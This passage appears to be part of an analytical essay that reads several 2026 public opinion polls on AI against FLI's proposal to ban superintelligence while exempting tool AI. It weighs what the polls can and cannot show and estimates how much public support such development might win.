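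Public opinion on AI in science is also mixed. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of adults expected harmful unintended outcomes from AI in science and technology, and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth expected both. FLI presents science as one of the main reasons to keep tools, but much of the public does not see even this use as safe.

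YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked American adults which tasks they had used AI for or would consider using it for. For translating text, 26% had used it and another 38% would consider it. For health advice, 30% had used it and 22% would consider it, but 42% would not. Half would not consider asking AI about a personal matter. Respondents distinguish between uses, much as FLI does when it talks about specific problems, but one chatbot can do all three tasks.

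A tool exemption would also leave in place much of what the public fears, including misuse and job losses. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

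### What respondents were not in a position to decide

A poll can show which of several options people prefer, but not whether those options are feasible. If a pollster offered "AI that cures diseases but never becomes superintelligent", most people would probably choose it. Engineers might still find that the most useful medical systems were general, autonomous and close to the prohibited level of capability, which would make the two kinds of AI hard to separate.

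The existing answers also don't show which systems people would count as tools. They might regard an expert chatbot that only answers questions as a tool and an agent that writes software unsupervised for a week as something else, or they might accept both. To find out, a pollster would have to describe such systems one by one and ask which should be legal. The pollster could also tell half the sample that tools could deliver cures just as soon as superintelligence, and the other half that a ban might delay cures by ten years. If support for the ban were equally high in both halves, Aguirre's claim would be much stronger.

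FLI's poll allows a rough estimate of how much buy-in superintelligence could get. If scientists agreed that it was safe, and everyone who had asked for proof accepted their judgement, the 34% who wanted proof would join the 16% who already supported development, bringing support to 50%. If the whole ambiguous group joined them, support would reach 66%, and the 30% who said "never" would still object. The Statement does not specify whether half or two-thirds would be "strong" buy-in, or whether Americans alone should be asked. These totals may be too high, because one in five respondents said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.
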